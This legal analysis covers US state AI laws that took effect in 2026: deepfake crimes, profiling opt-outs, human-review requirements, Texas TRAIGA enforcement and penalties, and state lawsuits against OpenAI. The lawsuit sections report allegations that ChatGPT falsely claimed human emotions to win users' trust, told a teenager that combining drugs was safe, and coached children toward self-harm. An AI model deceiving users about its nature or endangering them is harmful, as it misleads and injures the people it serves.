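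A boy who makes a realistic fake nude of a classmate very likely commits this crime if he posts it in a group chat to embarrass her, but not if he keeps it on his phone, because then he has disclosed nothing. The case is harder if he shows it to two friends for fun and hopes she never finds out. Showing it counts as disclosure, but he could deny any intent to humiliate her, and if she never learns of it, the prosecutor would struggle to prove that it harmed her. A stranger who sells fake nudes of actresses could similarly say that he wanted only money.

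The nudify app's developer is probably safe in Oregon as well. The app gives the picture to the user who asked for it, and the developer usually does not know the victim or want to humiliate her. Oregon also exempts online services for images that someone else provides, which protects the group chat's operator.

#### California: those who help

California's counterpart, AB 621, targets both the creation and the distribution of AI-generated sexual content, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), which included it in its list of laws for 2026. Victims could already sue under an existing law, which AB 621 expanded to let them also sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the unlawful disclosure of sexual deepfakes.

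That standard could apply to companies that neither Texas nor Oregon covers. A web host that keeps a deepfake site running after a victim has explained what the site does may not have the forbidden "sole intent" or any wish to humiliate anyone, but it may well be knowingly facilitating the site. It is less clear whether the standard would cover the maker of a general image generator, because knowing that some users will abuse a product is different from knowingly helping one of them. The maker would have a weaker defense if it kept receiving complaints about the same kind of picture and left the feature unchanged.

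## Decisions and jobs that must stay with people

Some of the January laws limit how far an organization can hand decisions or work to software. Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island let residents opt out of some profiling. Oregon, Illinois and Nebraska reserve certain titles, jobs and decisions for humans.

### Who can opt out of profiling

Two of the three privacy acts, Indiana's *Senate Enrolled Act No. 5* (2023) and Kentucky's *Application*, cover companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 residents in a calendar year, or 25,000 if they get more than half their revenue from selling data. The *Rhode Island Data Transparency and Privacy Protection Act* lowers the threshold to 35,000 customers, or 10,000 if the company gets more than a fifth of its revenue from selling data. It doesn't count data used only to complete a payment, so a shop isn't covered merely because it takes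 cards.

Residents can opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects." Each act defines that phrase with a fixed list of things that a company provides or denies. But the acts exempt most of the organizations that make those decisions.

| Decision on the list | Why the right to opt out often doesn't apply |
|---|---|
| Loans and other financial services | Financial institutions are exempt |
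| Insurance | Most insurers count as financial institutions under the federal privacy law that the acts cite |
| Employment | Data about job applicants and workers are exempt |
| Education enrollment | Colleges are exempt (in Kentucky, only public and nonprofit ones) |
| Health care | Providers that must follow federal health privacy rules are exempt |
| Criminal justice | State and local agencies are exempt |
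| Housing | Landlords have no general exemption, but much of the data in credit and tenant-screening reports is exempt |
| Necessities such as food and water | Shops have no general exemption; Indiana and Kentucky exempt utilities |

People applying for loans or jobs therefore usually can't use these acts to opt out. The right matters most for housing.

### The loan officer who always agrees

If a model recommends whether to approve each loan and a loan officer accepts every recommendation, an applicant cannot opt out in any of the three states. The lender is exempt whatever the officer does.

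The wording of the three acts matters if the same thing happens at a landlord large enough to be covered. In this example, the landlord uses a model to score applicants from their application forms and its own rent records, and a leasing manager approves every recommendation.

| | Definition of profiling | Decisions covered by the opt-out | Can the applicant opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Any automated processing | Any on the list | Yes |
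| Indiana | "Solely automated" processing | Any on the list | Probably |
| Rhode Island | Any automated processing | "Solely automated decisions" on the list | Probably not |

In Kentucky, the manager's role is irrelevant because neither the right in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Consumer rights request* nor the state's definition of profiling contains the word "solely." A 2026 amendment, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy*, mostly concerns data from smart televisions and leaves that definition in place.

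In Indiana, the applicant would argue that the model computes her score without human help, and that this is profiling even if a person later makes the decision. The landlord would reply that the manager's approval is part of the same processing, because the act defines processing as an operation "or set of operations," manual or automated. The applicant has the better argument, because legislators put "solely" in the definition of profiling but left it out of the right to opt out, which covers profiling "in furtherance of" a decision. She might lose if employees did part of the scoring, for example by grading her references.

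The Rhode Island applicant has to show that the decision was solely automated. She could call the manager's approval a formality, but the act doesn't define "solely automated" or set a minimum for the human's contribution, and an employee with the power to refuse made the final choice. The landlord may also fall outside the act if it runs its own model and shares no personal information, because the General Assembly wrote that the act is meant only for entities that collect, store and "sell or otherwise transfer or disclose" such information.

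Companies in Indiana and Kentucky have 45 days to respond to a request and can take another 45 when reasonably necessary, so even a successful request may come after someone else has rented the apartment. The applicant also may not know about the model. Kentucky requires companies to list the purposes for which they use data in their privacy notices. They must also conspicuously disclose that they sell data or target advertising, but not that they profile people.

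Neither state specifies what the landlord must do after the applicant opts out. The landlord can't reject her for opting out, because both acts forbid companies to deny goods or services in retaliation. Presumably a person then has to assess her application without the score.

Kentucky also gives some protection to people who never opt out. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to consumer data privacy* requires companies to assess profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of harms such as financial injury or unlawful disparate impact. The requirement applies to processing activities created or generated on or after June 1, 2026. The attorney general can demand the assessments, but the public can't see them.

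### California's test for human involvement

California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as the three privacy acts. However, businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). This is why some summaries treat the rules as already binding and others don't.

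The rules give people the right to opt out and to learn how the technology contributed to a decision about them. Unlike the three privacy acts, they cover employment decisions, including hiring, pay, work assignments and dismissal, as the law firm Littler explains. The rules also cover lending, but California's privacy law exempts data that lenders handle under the federal financial privacy law, so most loan applicants gain little.

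The central question is whether a technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. It does if the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

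- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The rules apply if a leasing manager clicks "approve" without opening the file, because she fails the second condition. They don't apply if she reads each file, even if she agrees with the model every time. Her record of agreement is good evidence of whether she is reading the files, though it isn't conclusive. If the model makes a mistake that a careful reader would notice in 2% of cases, she should find about ten in 500 files, and if she has found none, she probably isn't checking.

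California therefore deals better than Rhode Island does with human reviewers who approve automated decisions without real scrutiny, although an earlier draft of its rules was stricter. The draft that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) considered in March of that year also covered scores that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. It would have covered even a conscientious manager's decisions if she relied heavily on the score.

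In *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected to the narrower definition and warned that companies may claim that humans are monitoring decisions when they do so "in name only." The three conditions partly address this concern, but an applicant can't see what happened inside the company, and a business that thinks its reviewers are good enough won't offer her an opt-out.

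A business that uses covered technology sometimes doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. This is one of several exceptions the National Law Review describes. An appeal may help a rejected applicant more than an opt-out because she can use it after she learns the result.

### Nursing titles

Oregon's HB 2748 bars AI and other nonhuman entities from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse" or the abbreviation "RN." An app that advises patients on wound care as "Ava, RN" violates the law, but it can give the same advice as "Ava, your recovery guide."

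That makes the law easy to obey, and it doesn't directly protect nurses' jobs. It does keep patients from seeing "RN" on software and wrongly assuming that the adviser has passed an examination and could lose a license for bad advice. Illinois went much further in a separate law of August 2025, which bars AI from providing therapy whatever the product is called.

California's AB 489 resembles Oregon's law but covers health professions generally. California already prohibited unlicensed people from using certain terms that suggest a license. AB 489 lets licensing boards enforce those prohibitions against companies that develop or deploy AI, whether the term appears in an advertisement or in a chatbot's replies. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. A chatbot that tells a user "as a psychiatrist, I recommend a lower dose" would be a problem in California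 but not under Oregon's nursing law.

The bill sets no effective date later than California's default, so AB 489 took effect on January 1, 2026.

### College teaching and insurance denials

Illinois's HB 1859 requires the person who teaches a community college course to meet the state's qualifications for instructors. A college may not use AI in place of that person as the sole source of instruction, but faculty may use AI to supplement their teaching. The law doesn't apply to four-year universities.

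The word "sole" creates the same difficulty as in Rhode Island. A college could list a qualified professor for a course but have an AI tutor give every lesson and grade every paper. If the professor answered an occasional email, the college could argue that AI was not the sole source of instruction. The students could reply that AI had in effect replaced the professor. Illinois has no equivalent of California's three conditions, so a court would have to decide how much of the teaching the professor must do.

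Nebraska's LB 77, another of the January 2026 laws, bars an AI-based algorithm from being the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Most of the law concerns prior authorization, the approval that health insurers require before they pay for some treatments. California has had a similar rule since 2025, requiring a licensed professional to make such decisions.

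An insurer could satisfy the letter of Nebraska's rule with very little human work. ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the article misrepresented a routine process for speeding up payments. LB 77 might not have applied, because the software only matched diagnoses with approved tests and the denials concerned payment for care already given. But a doctor signed each denial, evidently without always reading the file.

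### Whether human reviewers protect people

The case for human review is that people can notice what a model has no data on. For example, a leasing manager may learn that an applicant missed payments during a month in the hospital. A named person can also explain a decision and take responsibility for it.

Some evidence from real decisions supports this. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined a Pennsylvania county where software scores reports of child neglect and workers choose which ones to investigate. If the county had followed only the scores, the gap between its investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' choices reduced it to 9%. The workers clearly weren't just following the scores, though the smaller gap doesn't prove that they chose better.

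The objection to human review is that many reviewers defer to the machine, particularly when it is usually right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

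Hiring experiments have had similar results. The participants in *No Thoughts Just AI*, described earlier, tended to adopt a biased AI's preferences. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those who knew theirs was weaker. If that holds elsewhere, human review will become less useful as models improve, unless employers give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

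Reviewers who do intervene can also make things worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

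These results are a problem for laws whose protections depend on whether a human took part. In Rhode Island, a company can cheaply avoid the law's protections by paying someone to click "approve." California requires a real review, which is better but hard to verify from outside. A regulator could check how long reviewers spend on each file, how often they disagree with the model, and whether they catch errors that the company has planted as a test. Kentucky avoids the problem because its opt-out right applies whether or not a person reviews the decision. The drawback is that people can opt out of a score even when a careful manager treats it as one minor consideration, but that seems reasonable for a decision about someone's home.

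Human review probably works better on appeal than as a routine step, because someone who contests a decision can point the reviewer to a particular mistake, such as an eviction that belongs to another tenant with the same name. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denials by private Medicare plans, and that the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed denials. The figures don't separate automated denials from others, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Most denials were never appealed, and a right to appeal does little for people who don't know about it or are too ill to use it.

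## Enforcement, penalties and legal protections for companies

A human reviewer can correct an honest mistake, but a person rejected on purpose needs outside help. Under TRAIGA, only the Texas attorney general can sue the company, while workers in Illinois and chatbot users in California can sue on their own.

### A Texas case from complaint to lawsuit

Suppose a Houston landlord instructs its AI screening tool to mark down applicants who seem to be Muslim. Religious discrimination in housing is already illegal, and the landlord intends to discriminate, so this violates section 552.056. A former employee shows the instruction to a woman the tool rejected.

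#### The complaint

A Texas consumer can start by complaining on the attorney general's website. TRAIGA required the office to post a way to do this by September 1, 2026. The Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*, on a test version of the site from June 2026, directs complaints about AI to the office's privacy complaint form. It is unclear whether the office had opened a separate page for TRAIGA by the deadline. The Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), a separate statute, also requires the attorney general to set up a page for AI complaints, and one page could serve both laws.

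A civil investigative demand under section 552.103 depends on a complaint through the "online mechanism" that TRAIGA requires, so if the applicant used the privacy form, the landlord could argue that it was the wrong one. That argument would probably fail, because TRAIGA requires only an online way for consumers to complain under the act.

The landlord would have a better argument if one of its own workers had complained about conditions at work, because TRAIGA's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. Infonaligy's *TRAIGA Enforcement Starts September 1*, a blog post by a company that sells compliance services, predicted that "any employee, customer, or competitor" would be able to file. Employees may well be able to submit the form, but their complaints might not support a demand.

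The attorney general's page also warns that complaints are open to the public and that the office may never contact the person again.

#### The demand

The attorney general can then order the landlord to describe the tool, its data and its safeguards. The demand can go only to "the person reported," so the company that made the tool doesn't have to answer unless someone reports it too. The procedure comes from the state's antitrust law, which lets the recipient ask a court to narrow or cancel a demand.

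TRAIGA does not require the attorney general to issue a demand before suing, and a copy of the landlord's instruction might be enough evidence without one. For the same reason, the office could act on violations from January 1 if it learned about them in some other way, although the title of Infonaligy's post suggests that enforcement had to wait until September 1.

The Texas attorney general's office also has a similar power under the state's consumer protection law, and that power does not depend on TRAIGA's complaint page. *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children* (Whitelock and Metrey, 2025) describes demands that Attorney General Ken Paxton sent to two AI developers in August 2025, before TRAIGA took effect, as part of an investigation into whether they had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

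#### Notice and cure

If the attorney general concludes that the landlord broke the law, he must send a written notice identifying the provisions violated and wait 60 days before suing. The landlord can prevent the lawsuit by curing the violation in that time, making any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat, and sending a written statement that it has done so, with supporting documents.

TRAIGA does not define what counts as curing a violation. If a landlord instructed an AI system to discriminate against applicants, it could argue that deleting the instruction is enough. The attorney general could reply that the landlord must also reconsider the people it rejected, which may be impossible if the apartments are gone. The act sets a higher penalty for "uncurable" violations, but the attorney general must still wait 60 days before suing.

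A cure period makes sense for TRAIGA's disclosure rules, because a clinic can easily forget to tell patients about AI. It is a poor fit for the main bans. Most of them apply only to people with a forbidden purpose, so the cure period mostly protects people who broke the law deliberately. They can continue until the state notices, then stop and pay no penalty. Supporters could fairly answer that a quick fix helps future rental applicants more than years of litigation would, but applicants who have already lost apartments get no compensation.

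### What a violation costs

If the landlord ignores the notice, Texas law provides for civil penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. The table shows the total penalty for one violation that continues for 30 days after the cure period.

| | Curable | Uncurable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | $10,000 to $12,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
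| Daily penalty for 30 days | $60,000 to $1,200,000 | $60,000 to $1,200,000 |
| Total | $70,000 to $1,212,000 | $140,000 to $1,400,000 |

Five days of penalties at the top daily rate equal the largest fixed penalty. The act includes no guidance for judges on choosing a rate within the range, although the highest is 20 times the lowest.

The table assumes that a court would add the daily penalty to the fixed one. The act joins the three amounts with "and," which supports adding them. A defendant could argue that the daily penalty replaces the fixed one when a violation continues. If a court agreed, the total would be $60,000 to $1,200,000.

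The total penalty also depends on when the daily count starts. The act refers to "each day the violation continues" without excluding the cure period. If a court counted from the date of the notice, the violation would span 90 days, and the daily penalties alone would total between $180,000 and $3.6 million.

The number of violations could affect the total penalty even more. If the landlord rejected 50 Muslim applicants and a court treated each rejection as an uncurable violation, the fixed penalties would be $4 million to $10 million. The landlord would argue that there was only one violation because section 552.056 forbids deploying a system and it deployed only one, and the wording favors that reading.

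Because the penalties have minimums, even a two-person company would owe at least $70,000 if its violation continued for 30 days after the cure period. For a large AI company, the $1.4 million maximum in the table is a minor expense.

The attorney general can also ask for an injunction, legal fees and the costs of the investigation. The bans cover development too, but he can't collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. He could presumably still seek an injunction in that case.

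After a court finds that a licensed professional committed a violation, a state licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the person's license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only if the attorney general recommends it. This could affect a doctor, for example, or a real estate agent who helped the landlord.

Penalties under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) go to the state. A rejected housing applicant can't sue under the act, but she can bring a case under federal fair housing law.

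### The defenses and the "safe harbor"

Section 552.105(e) lets a defendant avoid liability if "another person" used its AI system in a forbidden way. It protects the screening tool's maker if the tool was an ordinary product and the landlord typed in the instruction about Muslims.

Read literally, the defense would protect even a developer that deliberately built a religion filter, as long as a landlord then used it. That would make the ban nearly useless against developers, so a court would probably apply the defense only when the case against the developer rests entirely on someone else's misuse.

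The section also protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes that a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework.

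The act's example of such a framework is the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary guidance. Following the profile does not by itself excuse a company under TRAIGA. Advisers such as Infonaligy often call the provision a safe harbor, but that term usually means a company is protected if it follows certain steps.

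The framework directly affects the defense only for violations that a company finds by internal review. For example, a company that follows the profile but first learns of a violation from the attorney general has not found it by internal review. If a company's own red-teaming reveals the problem, it can use the defense even if it has never followed the profile. The framework may also help indirectly, since a company that follows it will probably test more and keep better records.

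The landlord could also argue that the attorney general's notice counts as feedback, because the attorney general is a "person who believes a violation has occurred." A court would almost certainly reject this argument, since it would give every company that received a notice a defense and the state could never win. Legislators could have prevented the argument by excluding feedback from the state.

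The defense for people who "discover" a violation is also odd when the violation depends on their own intent, because a landlord who wrote the instruction already knows about it. The defense fits a large company better. If headquarters found in an audit that a regional manager had written the instruction, the company could say that it discovered the violation. The defense also fits the few duties that don't depend on purpose, such as disclosure to patients.

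The act does not expressly require the company to fix what it discovers, so headquarters could find the instruction, leave it in place and still claim the defense. The state would reply that keeping the instruction was a new violation, which headquarters chose rather than discovered. The state's view seems stronger, so a company that wants to rely on the defense should correct the problem and record when it did.

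#### A presumption without a duty

TRAIGA also creates "a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter," so a court assumes the defendant was careful until the state proves otherwise. But the chapter almost never requires care, and the presumption is probably left over from the earlier bills, which did require it.

The presumption would do little to help the landlord, because a person can take care and still discriminate. It might help a clinic that has a good system for telling patients about AI but failed to tell one of them, although the disclosure rule doesn't mention care either.

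A defendant that believes in good faith that it has not violated the act can ask for an expedited hearing or a declaratory judgment, which is a court's ruling on what the law requires. This may be more useful than a presumption to an innocent company, such as a startup that needs a fast answer while it tries to raise money. But a company can't use this provision during the 60 days before a lawsuit, because it is not yet a defendant.

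### The sandbox and the advisory council

TRAIGA also creates a regulatory sandbox, a program that suspends certain legal requirements while a company tests a product under supervision. The Texas Department of Information Resources runs the program. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a license it would otherwise need, and the department can extend the test for good cause.

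For example, Texas licenses home inspectors, so a startup that wanted to sell home inspections by AI would need approval from both the department and the agency that licenses inspectors. Its application would have to describe the system, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how the startup would limit any harm, and show compliance with federal AI rules. Once admitted, the startup would report every three months on the system's performance, its risks and user feedback.

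During the test, the attorney general and state agencies can't punish the startup for violating laws the sandbox program waives. The immunity provisions don't mention private lawsuits, so a buyer who relied on a bad inspection could probably still sue. The program can't waive TRAIGA's bans and disclosure rules. It therefore offers relief from older licensing laws, which matter to a company that wants to automate a licensed profession but not to most chatbot makers.

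The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council is an advisory body of seven members who serve staggered four-year terms. The governor appoints three members, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each, and the governor chooses the chair from among the seven. The council must study the state's AI regulation, identify laws that hold back innovation and train state and local officials. It also looks for undue influence by technology companies and for AI tools that censor users or competitors. It can recommend removing a company from the sandbox, but it can't adopt binding rules or overrule an agency.

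It is unclear how far either project had progressed by late 2026. TRAIGA sets no opening date for the sandbox and no deadline for appointing the council, and the department can postpone the work if the legislature has appropriated no money for it. The department's annual report to legislators must state how many companies are in the sandbox.

### Who can sue under the other laws

The table compares the main remedies under the January laws. Companies may face other claims over the same conduct.

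| Law | Who can act | Cure period | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas TRAIGA | Attorney general | 60 days | Penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day; injunction |
| Illinois AI employment amendment | Workers, after filing a charge; the state | None | Back pay, damages, a job or promotion, legal fees |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Attorney general; prosecutors for the crime | 90 days | At least $1,000 per violation; criminal penalties |
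| Nevada AB 73 | The state; candidates shown in unlabeled material | None | Up to $10,000 per violation under the general campaign law; candidates' lawsuits |
| Oregon HB 2299 | Prosecutors | None | Up to 364 days in jail; a felony for repeat offenders |
| Indiana and Kentucky privacy acts | Attorney general | 30 days | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| Rhode Island privacy act | Attorney general | None | Up to $10,000 per violation |
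| California SB 53 | Attorney general; whistleblowers, over retaliation | None | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| California AB 2013 | Probably public lawyers, under the unfair competition law | None | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | None | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; injunction; legal fees |
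| California AB 489 | Professional licensing boards | None | Injunctions and the penalties of existing licensing laws |
| California AB 621 | Victims; public prosecutors | None | Damages of up to $250,000 in cases of malice |

California's AB 316 is missing from the table because it gives nobody a new right to sue. It removes a defense from other lawsuits.

#### Illinois: a charge before a lawsuit

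A worker who believes that an employer's AI discriminated against her has two years to file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights. The department normally has a year to investigate, though both sides can agree to an extension. She can also opt out early and go to court.

A person must file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights before she can sue. If investigators find substantial evidence, she can choose between a state court and the Illinois Human Rights Commission, which works like a specialized court for these cases. If they dismiss her charge, she can still sue or ask the commission to review the dismissal.

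This process is slow. If a screening tool rejected an applicant in March 2026, the applicant has until March 2028 to file, and the investigation could last until 2029. A lack of court decisions in the law's first year is therefore weak evidence of how well employers are complying.

A worker whose only complaint is that she received no notice about AI may have no loss to recover. She might win only an order requiring the employer to give notice, and perhaps legal fees. Some employers may consider that a small risk, though it is larger for an employer that failed to notify thousands of workers, because the Illinois attorney general can sue over a pattern of violations.

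#### New Hampshire and Nevada

New Hampshire's chatbot law makes the operator liable to the child or parent, but a family would apparently have to persuade the attorney general to sue. The 90-day cure period also seems long for an operator that knowingly steered a child toward self-harm.

In Nevada, candidates can go to court over an unlabeled deepfake without waiting for an official to act. But a candidate who finds one ten days before an election must first find out who paid for it, and then needs a court to act within days. The state's penalty of up to $10,000 may come after the votes are counted, and a well-funded campaign might treat it as an advertising expense.

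#### Private suits in California

SB 243 gives families the clearest right to sue of any of these laws. If a chatbot operator had no suicide protocol and a child was hurt, the family could claim its actual losses, which might be far more than $1,000.

Companies worry about the $1,000 minimum because it applies to each violation. If a company failed to show 10,000 children one required reminder, the minimum would total $10 million. But only a person who has suffered an injury can sue under SB 243, and a child who missed a reminder may not qualify. The injury requirement should block many of the weakest cases while letting serious ones proceed.

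Texas chose the opposite approach, which spares companies from private lawsuits but leaves enforcement to the attorney general's judgment. The attorney general also normally defends state agencies in court, so he has little reason to sue one that fails to disclose its chatbot. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Texas had taken no action against Elon Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, although California had opened an investigation. Musk was funding Attorney General Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. TRAIGA's "sole intent" test would make a case against Grok very weak, so the lack of action does not prove favoritism. But if an attorney general did favor a company, its victims could not sue under TRAIGA themselves.

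### Texas v. OpenAI

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23, 2026 in a state court in Collin County, near Dallas. The petition has two counts, neither of them under TRAIGA, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI incidents. One count is under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's main consumer protection law, and the other is under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act.

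Texas alleges in the first count that OpenAI failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and misrepresented it as safe and reliable, and that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions to win users' trust. In the second count, it alleges that the free version does not check users' ages at all and that OpenAI doesn't give parents the tools the SCOPE Act requires.

The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, the surrender of OpenAI's gains, and an injunction that would keep ChatGPT from minors in Texas. The injunction would also stop OpenAI from releasing any new model there until a court-approved outside evaluator had reviewed its safeguards. TRAIGA does not require an outside review before release, so Texas is asking a judge for a stricter rule than its legislature adopted. Smalley says the attempt to hold Altman personally liable is unusual.

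#### Why Texas used older laws

The statutes suggest several reasons why the petition omits TRAIGA. The most important is that TRAIGA, unlike the DTPA, would have required proof that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide or violence.

TRAIGA would also have delayed the case, because it gives companies a 60-day cure period and the DTPA does not. To sue on October 23, Texas would have had to send a notice by August 24, and OpenAI could then have tried to cure the violation. Paxton may also have had a political reason to avoid a delay, since he was running for the Senate and the suit came 11 days before the election.

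TRAIGA would not cover what OpenAI did before the law took effect in January 2026, and some of the events in the petition happened before then. Bot Mutiny reports that these include the death of a Texas teenager in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT told him that it was safe to combine two drugs, and a shooting at Florida State University the same year.

The DTPA may also produce larger penalties than TRAIGA, although its maximum per violation is lower. If a court found one violation for each of 100,000 Texans who saw a misleading claim, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. A court might count far fewer violations, but counting one per person would be harder under TRAIGA because its bans apply to developing or deploying a system.

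The older laws have weaknesses too. OpenAI can argue that its safety claims were true, or too general to mislead anyone. The SCOPE Act was written mainly for services where users interact with one another, have profiles and post content that others can see. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot people talk to privately is not such a service. Texas might respond that ChatGPT has features that let users share conversations.

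Texas could still add a TRAIGA claim after giving notice. Lawyers already combine the DTPA with other laws. For example, Texas mainly alleged anticompetitive conduct in its December 2025 case against the health software company Epic Systems, but added a deceptive practices claim, as Bracewell and Syed describe. A TRAIGA claim may likewise be most useful as a supplement to other claims, if internal documents reveal a forbidden purpose.

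### The enforcement record in 2026

Texas does not appear to have sued anyone under TRAIGA by early December 2026, though companies may have violated the act or received notices. A company that cures a violation within 60 days avoids a lawsuit, and TRAIGA does not require the attorney general to announce the notice or the cure.

Texas has readily sued technology companies, so reluctance to do so doesn't explain the lack of cases either. After its $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, the state won another of the same size from Google in October 2025 for tracking Texans' data without permission, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) reports that within a few days in May 2026, Paxton filed two DTPA suits, one against Netflix and one against Meta and WhatsApp, and opened an investigation into Meta's AI-powered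 glasses.

In August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), including Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the July hacking incident, a step Texas could take without TRAIGA. They called OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe an "imminent risk."

Other states have also relied on general laws against OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General announced what his office called the first state lawsuit against the company. The suit accused OpenAI of deceptive practices and concealing serious risks. Eight more states, including Nebraska and Idaho, sued on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT had coached children to harm themselves. Nebraska and Idaho could not have used their new chatbot laws, which take effect in July 2027.

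California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is something that harms the community as a whole, and states have used this old legal idea against makers of opioids and lead paint. If the case also includes a claim under SB 53, it could become the first court test of that act.

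Counting California and Texas, at least 11 states had sued OpenAI by the end of November. These cases suggest that state officials prefer laws whose meaning courts have already settled, even where a newer AI law might apply. This preference makes sense because a prosecutor could lose a large case over an untested phrase, but the meaning of the new laws will remain uncertain until someone brings a case under them.

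The other January laws outside California have produced no well-known court case either. In Illinois, the process may be too slow for a case to have appeared yet. Oregon's cases would be local prosecutions, which seldom attract national attention. In Nevada, the best-known image of the 2026 campaign carried the required label.

### A new attorney general in Texas

Paxton lost his Senate race and leaves office in January 2027. Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator from Dallas, won the election to replace him. Johnson beat Republican Mayes Middleton by more than five percentage points and will be the first Democrat in the job in almost 30 years, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026).

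All 31 Texas senators voted for TRAIGA, including Johnson and Middleton, so Johnson's vote doesn't show how eagerly he will enforce it.

In an interview on December 1, Johnson listed consumer protection, antitrust enforcement and market competition among his most urgent priorities and said the office had neglected them. These priorities concern technology companies but do not commit him to a position on AI. The OpenAI suit, a consumer protection case, fits them well.

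Johnson also plans to examine lawsuits he considers political stunts. Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen contentious cases since the election. The reported examples involve nonprofits and out-of-state doctors, not AI companies.

The change of attorney general matters more for TRAIGA than for most laws because only the attorney general can enforce it. *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026) quotes the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus as saying that the attorney general has "enormous discretion over which cases to pursue." Johnson said he does not intend to stop enforcing laws merely because he dislikes them.

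Texas also elected a new governor, who will eventually appoint members of the AI council. Both winners promised more industry regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. Johnson can pursue those goals under the DTPA without waiting for the legislature. He could also send OpenAI a TRAIGA notice in January and add a claim in March if OpenAI had not cured the violation, but that claim would require him to prove intent, which the current petition does not.

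## Federal preemption and constitutional challenges

Nathan Johnson can enforce TRAIGA only while it remains valid, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, but a year later it does not appear to have stopped any state from enforcing a January law.

### What can override a state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, but a president's instructions to federal agencies do not have that force. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills by executive order, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president can use an executive order to direct officials to sue a state or draft a rule. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025)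 explains that state laws stay enforceable in the meantime.

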